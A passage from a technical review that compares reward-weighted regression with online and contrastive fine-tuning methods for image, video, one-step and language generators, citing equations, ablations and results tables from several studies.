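Because $p\,\nabla\log p = \nabla p$, DFT raises the sum of the token probabilities, whereas ordinary fine-tuning raises the sum of their logarithms. The update to the correct token's logit is proportional to $1-p$ in ordinary fine-tuning and to $p(1-p)$ in DFT. At $p = 0.5$ these are 0.5 and 0.25, but at $p = 0.01$ they are 0.99 and about 0.01. With DFT, the model therefore learns very little from tokens to which it assigns low probability. This should help if those tokens are quirks of wording, but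 hurt if they contain the knowledge the developer wants to teach.

*On the Generalization of SFT* reports better results than ordinary fine-tuning in mathematics, coding and tasks that combine text with images. This is not evidence for reward weighting, because DFT's weights do not depend on whether an answer is good. If a dataset contains a likely wrong answer and an unlikely correct one, DFT favours the wrong one, whereas reward weights would favour the correct one. DFT therefore needs data that someone has already checked.

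Baheti and colleagues also tested the two kinds of weight together. Their version of GOLD, an earlier method, multiplies the reward by each token's current probability, which is given a lower limit. On HHA it scored 54.5, about the same as the 54.8 for reward weights alone. On the upvoted Reddit replies, the reward rose from 2.97 to 3.03, but the share of distinct three-word sequences fell from 0.65 to 0.41, even though the replies were slightly shorter, which would normally raise this share. Favouring tokens that already have a high probability seems to have made the replies more repetitive.

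### Judges, baselines and diversity

The next table compares the designs of the four studies that weight by an external reward. An unweighted baseline counts only if it used the same training outputs as the weighted run.

| Study | Training reward | Other judges or measures | Unweighted baseline | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Reward model | People, GPT-4 | No | Not measured |
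| Baheti and colleagues, HHA | Reward model | Larger reward model, people, GPT-4 | Yes | Distinct word sequences |
| Du and colleagues, HHA | Reward model, also used for scoring | GPT-4o | No | Not measured |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | GPT-4o rating, also used for scoring | Accuracy | No | Not measured |

Separate judges matter because a higher training reward doesn't always mean better answers. On MathDial with reasoning, STaR-GATE had the highest overall rating from GPT-4o, 2.46, but an accuracy of only 4.7%. SWiFt had a rating of 1.88 and the best accuracy, 19.3%, so ranking the two by reward alone would have put STaR-GATE ahead.

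The online baselines were often weak or missing. In the HHA experiment by Baheti and colleagues, PPO scored 48.0, below ordinary fine-tuning, and its responses were less than half as long as those of most other methods. They conclude that PPO needs a good starting model and a well-calibrated reward model. Beating this PPO run is little evidence of how reward weighting would compare with well-tuned PPO. Mukherjee and colleagues left out PPO and GRPO, arguing that these were not state-of-the-art for their task and needed token-level reward models.

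The diversity results on HHA are encouraging for reward weights. The share of distinct two-word sequences was 0.34 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.38 with linear reward weights, with responses of almost the same average length. DPO's share was 0.29, but its responses were over 50% longer than those of ordinary fine-tuning, and longer texts repeat more sequences.

This measure pools responses to thousands of different prompts, so a generator that always gave the same answer to a given prompt could still score well if its answers to different prompts differed. Detecting that kind of collapse requires comparing several samples for each prompt, which none of the four studies reports.

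## Experiments with image and video generators

Most of the language experiments used text from sources other than the generator being trained, so training would have changed the generator even with equal weights. In 2023, Lee and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on its own images, mixed with some ordinary pretraining images. With equal weights, training on its own images would have aimed to reproduce the original model. A large improvement therefore has to come from the reward weights or the added pretraining images.

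### Colours, counts and backgrounds

Each of the 2,700 prompts combined an object with a colour, a number from one to six, a background, or several of these. Five of the 25 objects (bear, tiger, rabbit, rose and wolf) appeared only in the evaluation. Two people labelled the 27,528 images and rated 70% as good for colour prompts and 67% for background prompts, but only 34% for counting prompts.

The reward model starts from CLIP, a network that turns images and captions into comparable vectors. A small network on top maps the vectors for an image and a prompt to a reward between 0 and 1. As a second task, Lee and colleagues trained the reward model to score an image's true prompt above false prompts they had written, such as "blue dog" for an image that a person had called good for "red dog". On prompts outside the training set, the reward model's choice between two images matched people's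 choice roughly 80% of the time, more often than CLIP's own similarity score did.

Each of the 10,000 fine-tuning updates then used 256 of the generator's own images, weighted by their rewards, and 256 unweighted pretraining images. This made about 60 passes over the roughly 40,000 scored images but only four over the pretraining images.

Nine raters compared four images from the fine-tuned generator with four from the original on each of 120 prompts, half of which included the reserved objects. Lee and colleagues also tested a method without fine-tuning, in which the original generator generates 16 images and the reward model picks the best four. The table shows the percentages of individual votes, averaged over six groups of prompts. The remaining votes were ties.

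| Comparison | Better match to prompt | Worse match | Better image quality | Worse quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned against original | 61 | 12 | 45 | 36 |
| Best 4 of 16 against original | 57 | 13 | 39 | 30 |
| Fine-tuned against best 4 of 16 | 38 | 26 | 35 | 38 |

Lee and colleagues summarise the first comparison as an improvement of "up to 47%" in matching the prompt. On half of the prompts, at least seven of the nine raters preferred the fine-tuned images. The 47% appears to be the gap between that share and the original generator's, and doesn't mean that 47% more images were correct.

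Counting improved most, with 69% of votes for the fine-tuned generator. The share was also 69% for the reserved objects, so what the generator learned about number carried over to animals missing from its scored images. Linear weights should have worked against counting, because if the rewards had matched the labels exactly, an image for a colour prompt would have had, on average, about twice the weight of one for a counting prompt.

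Lee and colleagues report a slight decline in image quality after fine-tuning, because the original generator won seven or more votes on 15% of prompts and the fine-tuned generator did so on 10%. But the fine-tuned generator won more votes in total. Raters disagreed widely on quality, so these votes are weak evidence in either direction.

Picking the best 4 of 16 images worked nearly as well as fine-tuning. In the direct comparison, strong majorities preferred the fine-tuned images for matching the prompt on 20% of prompts and the selected images on 10%. For quality, strong majorities preferred the selected images on 20% of prompts and the fine-tuned images on 3%. The main advantage of fine-tuning here is that it takes less computation per request, since selection requires generating four times as many images and scoring them with a reward model.

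### How extra images limited the damage

An ablation gives clearer evidence about image quality. It uses the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the statistics of generated and real images are more alike.

| Training images | FID | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 13.97 | 0.43 |
| Labelled | 26.59 | 0.69 |
| Labelled and unlabelled | 21.02 | 0.79 |
| Labelled, unlabelled and pretraining | 16.76 | 0.79 |

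Training on the labelled images alone nearly doubled the FID. Adding the unlabelled images improved both the FID and the reward, so the generator had probably overfitted to the smaller set. Adding the pretraining images lowered the FID further without reducing the reward. Together, the two additions undid about 78% of the increase in FID.

The rewards in this table come from the same model that supplied the training weights, so the human votes are better evidence that the images matched their prompts. The ablation also has no run with equal weights. This omission matters less than in the language experiments, because training the generator on its own images with equal weights would have given it no new information about counting.

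The fine-tuned generator sometimes produced oversaturated colours, duplicated objects or less varied images for the same prompt. Lee and colleagues think the oversaturation came from the labels. Raters judged mainly whether an image matched its prompt, and similar saturated images had scored well. A weighted loss reinforces everything in a high-scoring image, including features the raters ignored.

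### Reward weights for video

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, compared RWR with two other ways of training on the same kind of feedback. They generated 108,000 videos with 12 text-to-video models and had annotators compare 182,000 pairs of them. The annotators judged visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt separately, and could declare ties.

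The VideoReward model scores visual quality, motion quality and text alignment separately. It computes the visual and motion scores before it processes the prompt, so the prompt's wording can't affect them. Excluding ties, its scores agreed with annotators on 72% to 76% of pairs.

Liu and colleagues' version of RWR, Flow-RWR, multiplies each video's velocity loss by $\exp(r)$, where $r$ is either the average of the three scores or the prompt-matching score alone. As printed, the loss has a temperature of 1. It also omits a factor from their derivation that depends only on the noise level. Omitting this factor doesn't change the exact solution, because the best velocity can be found separately at each noise level, but it will make an imperfect network fit some noise levels better and others worse.

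The first alternative, which they call supervised fine-tuning, trains only on the preferred video of each pair, so it is filtered fine-tuning with the best of two. The second, Flow-DPO, also uses the rejected video. Let $e^w_\theta$ and $e^l_\theta$ be the generator's squared velocity errors on the preferred and rejected videos, and $e^w_{\text{ref}}$ and $e^l_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model's. Flow-DPO minimises

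$$-\log\sigma\Big(-\tfrac{b}{2}\big[(e^w_\theta - e^w_{\text{ref}}) - (e^l_\theta - e^l_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big)$$

where $b$ is a positive constant. The loss falls when the generator fits the preferred video better, or the rejected one worse, than the reference model does.

All three methods fine-tuned the same internal video generator. The first four result columns below show how often VideoReward scored the fine-tuned generator's video above the original's, averaged over three sets of prompts. The last column gives the total score on VBench, a separate benchmark, for the generators trained on all three qualities.

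| Method | Visual quality | Motion quality | Prompt match | Prompt match, trained on it alone | VBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 83.2 |
| Preferred videos only | 56.8 | 72.5 | 52.3 | 57.2 | 82.3 |
| Flow-RWR | 57.5 | 70.8 | 52.5 | 58.5 | 82.3 |
| Flow-DPO | 87.3 | 73.8 | 72.3 | 73.0 | 83.4 |

Flow-RWR did no better than training on the preferred videos. The small differences between them are probably noise, since the percentages for the hardest set of prompts imply only about 71 comparisons. Flow-DPO did much better on visual quality and prompt match.

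VideoReward also labelled the preferences used for training, so it isn't an independent measure. The human evaluation compared only Flow-DPO with the original generator. But VBench gives the same ranking and places both Flow-RWR and filtering below the original.

The source of the videos may explain part of this. Liu and colleagues relabelled their existing training set with VideoReward, which suggests the training videos came from the 12 other models, some of them old and weak. Flow-RWR and filtering imitate the training videos, including any faults that good and bad videos share. Flow-DPO learns mainly from differences within a pair, so shared faults should affect it less.

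The weights may also have been too flat. Liu and colleagues also tested guidance, which uses the gradient of a reward model for noisy videos to steer the original generator toward a distribution with weights $\exp(wr)$. With $w = 100$ and only the prompt-matching reward, guidance won 70% of comparisons on one set of prompts, while Flow-RWR won 50%. The two methods use rewards on different scales, so this doesn't establish that Flow-RWR needed a temperature of 0.01, but it does mean that a single run at $\beta = 1$ is a poor test of exponential weights.

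When Liu and colleagues let Flow-DPO's strength vary with the noise level, as their derivation implies it should, its win rate for matching the prompt fell to 28% on one set of prompts. Training for too long also badly damaged the videos, so they trained only small added matrices instead of all the generator's parameters.

### Where the weights act during generation

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, show that many methods for fine-tuning diffusion and flow models amount to the same regression problem. The network learns the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of noisy images. For a target with weights $\exp(r/\beta)$, the ideal score at a noisy image $z$ is

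$$s^*(z,t) = s_{\text{ref}}(z,t) + \nabla_z \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(r(y)/\beta) \mid y_t = z\big]$$

The second term points toward noisy images that are more likely to end up with a high reward. It is intractable to compute exactly, and the methods differ mainly in how they estimate it. Some differentiate the reward model, which gives steady estimates, but the usual approximations are badly biased when $z$ is mostly noise. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO use only the rewards of finished images. Their estimates are unbiased but vary widely when $z$ is almost clean.

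Lee, Chang and colleagues do not include RWR among the methods that fit their regression exactly. They say that DiffusionNFT, which one can interpret as reward-weighted regression, is closely connected to their regression but does not reduce to it. RWR does have the same ideal score, because the exact solution of weighted denoising is the score of the tilted distribution. It reaches that score by fitting a weighted average over clean training images with noise added, without estimating the second term.

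The effect of the weights depends on how noisy $z$ is. If $z$ is mostly noise, many training images could have produced it, and the weights influence how much each one contributes to the best prediction. If $z$ is almost clean, only one training image is likely to have produced it, so that image's weight cancels out of the average and the best prediction is the same as without weights. With a finite dataset, RWR should therefore mainly change features that are determined early in sampling, such as the number of objects, and affect fine detail only through the network's ability to generalise.

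The experiments in *Reward Score Matching* suggest that changes early in generation are enough for some tasks. Lee, Chang and colleagues trained the image generator SD3.5-M on the reward from GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check the objects, counts, colours and positions in an image. They put all their extra sampling into the first four, noisiest steps of generation. The model's GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.97, using an estimated fifth of the training compute that an earlier method needed to reach the same score. Their method draws new samples throughout training, so the result is not direct evidence about offline RWR, but it is consistent with the large gains in counting that the 2023 experiment found.

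### One-step generators and moving targets

A one-step generator turns noise into an image in a single pass through the network. In general, it has neither a likelihood nor a denoising loss for a given image, so there is no $\ell_\theta$ to multiply by a weight. Wang, Cheng and Ying (2026), in *Aligning One-Step Generative Models with Reward-Weighted Transport Distillation*, get around this by using the weights to build a target for each image that the generator produces. For each prompt, their method (RWTD) works as follows:

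1. Generate 24 images with the current generator and 24 with the reference model, and score them all.
2. Give each image a weight of $\exp(r/\beta)$. Rescale the weights so that the reference images have a total weight of $\rho$ and the current images $1-\rho$. The main experiments use $\rho = 0.15$.
3. Convert the images to feature vectors with a fixed vision network. Match each current image to nearby target images, so that every target receives its share of the weight and the total squared distance is small. This is an optimal transport problem, which a standard algorithm solves approximately.
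4. Move each current image's features a fifth of the way toward the average of its matched targets.
5. Train the generator to produce an image with the shifted features from the same noise, then start again with new samples.

With $\rho = 1$, the target is the usual tilted reference distribution. With a smaller $\rho$, each round also tilts the generator's latest distribution, and the effect accumulates. If every update were exact, training would settle at

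$$p_\infty(y) = \frac{\rho}{Z}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{1-\kappa\exp(r(y)/\beta)}$$

where the constant $\kappa$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the four-output example at $\beta = 1$, lowering $\rho$ from 1 to 0.15 raises the best output's probability from 0.29 to 0.86 and the mean reward from 1.76 to 2.77. With $\rho = 0$, training keeps sharpening the distribution until only the highest-reward outputs remain.

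RWTD raised the GenEval score of SANA Sprint, a one-step generator with 1.6 billion parameters, from 0.73 to 0.80. Most of the gain came from better object placement, which rose from 0.54 to 0.73, while counting rose only from 0.59 to 0.61. On SDXL Turbo, another one-step generator, the overall score rose from 0.55 to 0.61. The training prompts did not overlap with the test prompts, but the training reward used the same kind of detector checks as GenEval, so these scores measure what the generators were trained to do.

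A second experiment used HPSv2, a reward model of human preferences, to train SANA Sprint. The table shows how $\rho$ affected the result. PickScore is another preference model, which was not used in training. The last column measures how much the images for one prompt differ visually.

| Generator | HPSv2 | PickScore | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.31 | 22.75 | 0.652 |
| $\rho = 1$ | 31.52 | 22.98 | 0.601 |
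| $\rho = 0.45$ | 31.74 | 23.00 | 0.588 |
| $\rho = 0.15$ | 32.45 | 23.04 | 0.580 |
| $\rho = 0$ | 28.50 | 21.57 | 0.414 |

The fixed target at $\rho = 1$ produced about 57% of the HPSv2 gain seen at $\rho = 0.15$. The share was about the same on GenEval, where $\rho = 1$ reached 0.77. Letting the target follow the generator produced the rest of the gain, but only when the mix still included some reference images. Without them, even the training reward fell below its original level.

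RWTD can't run on a dataset of scored images alone. A developer could generate and score the reference images in advance, but the matching step needs new images from the current generator at every update, even at $\rho = 1$. Each update scored 1,536 images, so the 550 updates for GenEval required about 845,000 scores. That is feasible with an automatic reward, but not with people rating each image.

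Wang and colleagues also tested a variant they call reward-weighted regression, which drops the matching step and assigns each current image a random target drawn in proportion to the weights. It raised HPSv2 to 31.39, compared with 31.92 for RWTD at the same temperature, but PickScore fell to 22.70, slightly below the original's.

This experiment shows that a one-step generator needs sensibly matched targets. When the target is unrelated to the noise that produced the image, the generator minimizes squared error by moving every image toward the same average. A diffusion model avoids this problem because its input is a noisy version of the target image. The experiment is therefore not evidence that RWR works badly when it weights a denoising loss, as it does in diffusion models.

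### Following the reward's gradient

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Few-Step Generative Models by Amortizing Sample-based Variational Inference*, aim at the ordinary tilted distribution without weighting samples. Their method, FAV, handles generators that need one or a few steps. At each update it draws images from the current generator and moves them by

$$\phi(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[k(y',y)\Big(\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y') + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\nabla r(y')\Big) + \nabla_{y'}k(y',y)\Big]$$

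where $k$ measures how close two images are. The first term pulls images toward regions where the reference model puts them, the second toward higher rewards, and the third pushes them apart so that they don't all end up in the same place. The generator then learns to produce the moved images directly, which is what "amortizing" means in the title. For images, all of this happens in the feature space of a vision network.

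The reference model's density is unknown, so FAV estimates the density's gradient from reference samples. These samples can come from a fixed dataset, but the images FAV moves must come from the current generator. FAV also needs the reward's gradient. For a reward that is not differentiable, such as file size, it estimates a gradient from many extra reward evaluations.

In one test, training a four-step ImageNet generator with FAV on an aesthetic score raised that score from 4.80 to 6.61. DRaFT, which sends the reward's gradient back through the generator, reached 6.58. HPSv2 hardly changed with FAV (from 26.14 to 26.01) but fell to 25.00 with DRaFT. Training and testing used the same 32 image classes, so this experiment doesn't show whether the gains extend to other classes.

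Wang and colleagues also ran FAV on SANA Sprint. With HPSv2 as the reward, which has a usable gradient, FAV raised the HPSv2 score to 35.74, compared with 32.45 for RWTD, but its GenEval score fell to 0.72 while RWTD's rose to 0.75. When the reward was GenEval's detector, which provides no gradient, FAV did not improve on the initial 0.73, despite using four times as many reward evaluations per update as RWTD. These are a competitor's runs of FAV, but they suggest that reward weights are most useful where gradients are unavailable.

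Robot control allows a more direct comparison with weighted training. Lee, Kang and colleagues tested FAV on 56 tasks, using fixed datasets of recorded actions and a learned function that estimates the future reward of any action. FAV averaged 54, while FAWAC, which trains a flow model to imitate the recorded actions with reward-based weights, averaged 19. Both learned without new trials on the robot, but FAV kept drawing new actions from its generator and followed the gradient of the estimated reward. It could therefore move toward actions that FAWAC could not imitate because they were missing from the data.

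## Comparisons with methods that sample anew or learn from bad outputs

Methods that outperform RWR usually differ from it in more than one way. They may draw fresh samples as the generator changes, push down the probability of bad outputs, or estimate the gradient differently. All of these changes fit into one formula for the direction of an update:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[w(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

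In offline RWR, $\mu$ is a fixed distribution and the weight $w$ is never negative. For diffusion and flow models, it uses the denoising loss as a surrogate for the log-likelihood. Online reinforcement learning usually samples from the current generator, so $\mu = \pi_\theta$, and uses the signed advantage as the weight. With diffusion models, it often computes the log-likelihood from the individual denoising steps. A comparison that changes the sampling distribution, the weight and the likelihood term all at once can't show which change mattered.

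Fresh samples also make negative weights safer. An output with weight −1 contributes $-\mu(y)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$ to the update, where $\mu(y)$ is the output's share of the training samples. Suppose a bad answer makes up 10% of a fixed dataset, and training has cut its probability to 1 in 10,000. If the generator has one logit (an adjustable score) per output, the fixed dataset still pushes that answer's logit down with a strength of about 0.1. With fresh samples the strength is about 0.0001, because the generator rarely produces the answer. The runaway that negative weights can cause is therefore mainly a problem in offline training.

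### What fresh samples can add

If every fit is exact, $n$ rounds of exponential weighting at temperature $\beta$ give a distribution proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(nr/\beta)$, the same target as a single offline round at $\beta/n$. The advantage of several rounds is that each needs less extreme weights.

For the generator with four possible outputs and rewards 0 to 3, three rounds at $\beta = 1$ and one round at $\beta = 1/3$ both lead to a mean reward of 2.84. The single round has an effective sample size of 7% of the data. When each of the three rounds draws fresh samples, their effective sample sizes are 38%, 60% and 83%, because each round starts from a better generator.

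Repetition helps filtering even more. *PRDP* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes RAFT as an online variant of fine-tuning on high-scoring samples, which regenerates its dataset with the latest generator. If each round keeps the best of four samples, every fit is exact and no scores tie, then two rounds have the same target as one round of best of 16, and three rounds have the same target as one round of best of 64. Three rounds take 12 samples per prompt instead of 64. The saving is smaller with a real generator, which has to learn what good outputs have in common from a limited number of winners.

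Methods that draw new samples during training can also reinforce improvements that come from generalisation. Black and colleagues trained an image generator on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", which the original model never got right. An offline dataset for that prompt would have contained no successes to weight. Training on other animals and activities improved the dolphin images too, and online training could then reward the first successes. Offline training might generalise to the same prompt, but it can't reinforce the improvement because it draws no new samples.

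### DDPO against repeated reward weighting

Black and colleagues compared RWR with their own method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). DDPO treats generation as a sequence of small decisions. Let $z_T$ be the initial noise, $z_0$ the finished image, and the other $z_t$ the images in between. Each denoising step draws $z_{t-1}$ from a normal distribution whose mean the network predicts, so the probability of each step is easy to compute even though the probability of the finished image is not. The gradient of the expected reward is

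$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(z_0,x)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,x)\Big]$$

One version of DDPO updates the generator once per batch of samples. Another updates it four times and, like PPO, corrects for the change in the generator with a clipped probability ratio.

The generator was Stable Diffusion v1.4. One reward favoured small JPEG files and another favoured large ones, both on prompts naming 398 animals. The third reward was the score from an aesthetics model trained on 176,000 human ratings, on prompts naming 45 common animals. Black and colleagues plotted reward against the number of images scored. DDPO clearly beat RWR on all three tasks, and the version of DDPO with four updates did slightly better than the other version. Within RWR, exponential weights did about as well as a threshold that appears to keep the top tenth of the images for each prompt.

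The similar results for the two weighting rules are hard to interpret. The paper lists an inverse temperature of 0.2 for the exponential weights, which means $\beta = 5$. On the raw aesthetic scale, an image that scores one point higher than another would get only 22% more weight. Weights this close to equal should have much less effect than discarding nine tenths of the images. Either the rewards had a larger spread in the formula than on the raw scale, or 0.2 was the temperature itself.

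Both methods were online, so the gap between them doesn't measure the difference between offline and online training. RWR drew 10,000 images per round and DDPO drew 256, so after 50,000 scored images each, RWR had finished five rounds and DDPO about 195.

Black and colleagues tested whether fresher samples would help RWR by using more, smaller rounds. This helped up to a point and then hurt, and RWR never reached DDPO's final reward. However, they kept the number of updates per round fixed. With 400 updates of 128 images each, training uses each image about 51 times in a round of 1,000 images, but only about five times in a round of 10,000. Overfitting to the small rounds could explain the decline.

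They name the training objective and the freshness of the samples as the two main differences between DDPO and RWR. The methods also differ in the sign of their weights. DDPO subtracts each prompt's average reward, so it pushes the generator away from below-average images, while RWR only gives those images less weight.

Repeated rounds also caused a problem that does not arise in single-round training. Text-to-image models usually combine a prediction made with the prompt and one made without it, a technique called classifier-free guidance. When Black and colleagues trained only the prediction made with the prompt, RWR with a threshold got worse after the first round. They think the two predictions fell out of balance, which degraded the samples for the next round. Training the combined prediction solved the problem but did not change the result of a single round.

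### DPOK against a fixed set of images

*DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to a direct comparison of offline and online training. Its online method uses the same kind of step-by-step policy gradient as DDPO and adds a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. The offline method is reward-weighted training on images from the original generator. Both methods started from Stable Diffusion v1.5 and used 20,000 images and the same reward model, ImageReward. Each run trained on one of four prompts, such as "Four wolves in the park".

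DPOK reached a higher ImageReward score than weighted training on every prompt. Images from weighted training also scored lower than DPOK's on a separate aesthetics model, and sometimes lower than the original generator's. Eight people compared sets of four images and on average preferred DPOK's for both prompt match and quality.

The fixed dataset was large for one prompt, so poor coverage is a less obvious explanation here than with 16 samples per prompt. The weights were probably part of the problem. They were linear in the reward, and the training loss included a KL term of strength $\gamma$. Fan, Watkins and colleagues tried two versions of this term. One adds $\gamma$ to every reward, and the other penalises differences between the new network's predictions and the original's. If the original network is accurate, both versions have the same exact solution, a distribution proportional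 to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y)+\gamma\big)$$

A large $\gamma$ makes the weights nearly equal. In an experiment on one prompt, the KL term improved the aesthetic score of weighted training but generally lowered its ImageReward score. The main comparison used this term, so the weighted run had a conservative target. Keeping only the best 1% would have left 200 images with much higher rewards, but the study didn't test this.

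Fan, Watkins and colleagues give several reasons to expect online training to do better. One is that it can reach images outside the pretrained model's range, while weighted training can only imitate images inside it. This can't be true of the exact optimum, because the KL penalty is infinite for a generator that produces images the reference model never could. In practice, though, online training can move to images that are possible but too rare to appear among 20,000 samples. Their other main reason is that online training queries the reward model on the new images, so it makes more use of the reward model's ability to generalise.

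### The same loss with fixed and fresh images

PRDP gives the cleanest test of fresh samples, because Deng and colleagues ran the same method both ways. It uses the fact that the tilted distribution $\pi^*$ satisfies $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. For two outputs $a$ and $b$ of the same prompt, the unknown $Z$ cancels, and PRDP minimises

$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}-\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\Big)^2$$

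PRDP trains the generator to predict the difference in reward between two images from how much their probabilities change. For diffusion models, these are the probabilities of the whole denoising sequence. If the rewards are 2 and 0 at $\beta = 1$, the ratio of the better image's probability to the worse one's should grow by a factor of 7.4. If the ratio overshoots, the loss pushes it back, so PRDP can learn from bad images without the runaway that negative weights cause.

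Deng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 on 45 prompts, with HPSv2 or PickScore as the reward. The online run scored 512 new images in each of 100 rounds. The offline run first scored 51,200 images from the original generator, over 1,100 per prompt, and then made the same number of updates. The online run matched the final offline reward after about 10 rounds, having scored about a tenth as many images, and continued to improve.

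In theory both runs have the same optimum, so the gap comes from limited data and imperfect training. The original generator's images contain little information about the kinds of images the new generator often produces. PRDP also limits how far each update can move from a recent snapshot of the generator. If the offline run kept the original generator as its snapshot, that limit would also have restricted its improvement.

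Online training can also fail. On the 45 prompts, DDPO raised HPSv2 from 0.286 to 0.340, close to PRDP's 0.347. But when Deng and colleagues trained on more than 100,000 prompts, DDPO's score on training prompts fell from 0.269 to 0.246, while PRDP reached 0.318. Some of DDPO's images were meaningless noise. DDPO estimates a running average reward for each prompt, and a run of 1,000 rounds with 64 prompts each visits most of these prompts once or not at all. Many of the averages would then be based on only eight images, which may be one cause of the instability. Deng and colleagues did not test RWR at this scale.

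### Policy gradients with the ordinary denoising loss

*Advantage Weighted Matching* gives a strong reason to doubt Black and colleagues' claim that DDPO succeeds because of its step-by-step gradient. Its method, AWM, generates a group of 24 images for each prompt, computes each image's advantage, and multiplies the ordinary flow-matching loss by that advantage. This is the RWR loss with signed weights and fresh samples. Another term keeps the network's predictions close to those of a slowly changing copy of itself.

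The paper shows that, near the current generator, the expected gradient of DDPO at each noise level is a positive multiple of the AWM gradient, apart from errors due to taking finite steps. The difference is mainly in the noise of the estimates. AWM's target comes from the finished image, while DDPO's comes from the next, slightly cleaner image, which still contains random noise. With noise levels running from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise, moving from level $b$ to level $a$ adds this much variance to each coordinate of the target:

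$$\kappa(a,b)=\frac{(1-b)^2a^2}{b^2\big(b^2(1-a)^2-a^2(1-b)^2\big)}$$

For a step from 0.5 to 0.45, this is 8.1. The target based on the finished image has an average variance of at most 4 at that noise level, so the extra noise is at least twice as large, and shorter steps increase it. In pretraining experiments on two small-image datasets, with the same architecture and settings, the noisier targets consistently produced worse images.

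On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, AWM needed much less computation than Flow-GRPO, which applies DDPO's approach to flow models:

| Generator and reward | Flow-GRPO score | GPU hours | AWM score | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M, text in images | 0.89 | 416 | 0.92 | 22 |
| SD3.5-M, PickScore | 23.01 | 956 | 23.11 | 28 |
| FLUX, text in images | 0.95 | 344 | 0.95 | 40 |
| FLUX, PickScore | 23.08 | 339 | 23.08 | 50 |

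On GenEval, the paper reports a speedup of 16.5 times in its results and 8 times in a figure caption. Lower variance explains only part of these speedups. AWM can also use any sampler, trains on only six noise levels per image, and does not use classifier-free guidance.

With fresh samples and signed advantages, RWR's denoising loss trains faster than the step-by-step gradient. RWR's disadvantage against DDPO is therefore more likely to come from its older samples, its lack of negative weights, or both, than from the loss.

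### What negative examples contribute

An ablation by Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, tests the use of bad images while keeping the samples fresh. Their method converts each reward to a number $r$ between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an image of average quality for its prompt. If $v_{\text{old}}$ is the velocity network that generated the images and $v$ is the usual flow-matching target, the loss is

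$$r\,\|v_\theta^{+}-v\|^2+(1-r)\,\|v_\theta^{-}-v\|^2$$

$$v_\theta^{+}=(1-\lambda)v_{\text{old}}+\lambda v_\theta,\qquad v_\theta^{-}=(1+\lambda)v_{\text{old}}-\lambda v_\theta$$

The prediction $v_\theta^-$ mirrors $v_\theta^+$ across $v_{\text{old}}$, so fitting $v_\theta^-$ to a bad image moves $v_\theta$ away from that image. Since both terms are squared errors with non-negative weights, the loss can't fall below zero.

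The exact solution is closely related to RWR. Let $v_{\text{RWR}}$ be the solution of weighted flow matching on the same images, with $r$ as a linear weight. At a noisy image $z$, the best velocity for DiffusionNFT is

$$v_{\text{old}}+\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[r\mid z]}{\lambda}\,\big(v_{\text{RWR}}-v_{\text{old}}\big)$$

In nearly pure noise, $\mathbb{E}[r\mid z]$ is about 0.5, so at $\lambda = 1$ the solution is almost the same as for RWR. A smaller $\lambda$ takes a larger step in the same direction. Zheng and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 or 0.1.

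Removing the negative term made rewards collapse almost instantly. At $\lambda = 1$, this removal leaves online RWR with linear weights. Since an exact fit to the target would raise the mean reward, the more likely cause is that the generator repeatedly copies its own flawed images. The weights average 0.5, so much of each update pulls the generator toward what it already produces, including errors from the sampler. When $v_\theta = v_{\text{old}}$, the negative term changes the effective weight from $r$ to $2r-1$, which averages zero and cancels this pull.

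Another of their tests fits this explanation, since samplers that add random noise at each step gave worse training results than deterministic ones, especially on PickScore, which is sensitive to noise in the images. But positive weights alone don't always cause a collapse. In Black and colleagues' experiments, rewards rose over several rounds of RWR, each with 10,000 images. Zheng and colleagues themselves note that filtered fine-tuning remains a strong baseline for language models.

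They also varied how quickly the generator that produces the training images follows the one being trained. When they copied the new parameters after every round, training progressed quickly at first and then became unstable. A very slow update was stable but took too long to be practical. The best schedule started fast and slowed down later, so samples from the newest parameters are not always the best. AWM performed only slightly worse when it sampled from a smoothed copy of the generator and corrected for the difference.

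In direct comparisons on four rewards, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO in wall-clock time. It raised the GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 within about 1,000 rounds, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The starting score is low because Zheng and colleagues turned off classifier-free guidance. The untrained model scores 0.63 with guidance on.

### Language models

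Language models compute exact token probabilities, so RWR and online methods can use the same log-likelihood gradient. Comparisons on text therefore only need to separate the effect of fresh samples from the effect of negative weights. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) analyses supervised, contrastive and online methods on small illustrative problems and full-scale language models. It groups methods that use on-policy sampling (drawing from the current generator) with methods that use negative gradients, and calls their objectives mode-seeking. Offline RWR uses neither, and its forward KL divergence favours covering the whole target distribution over concentrating on part of it.

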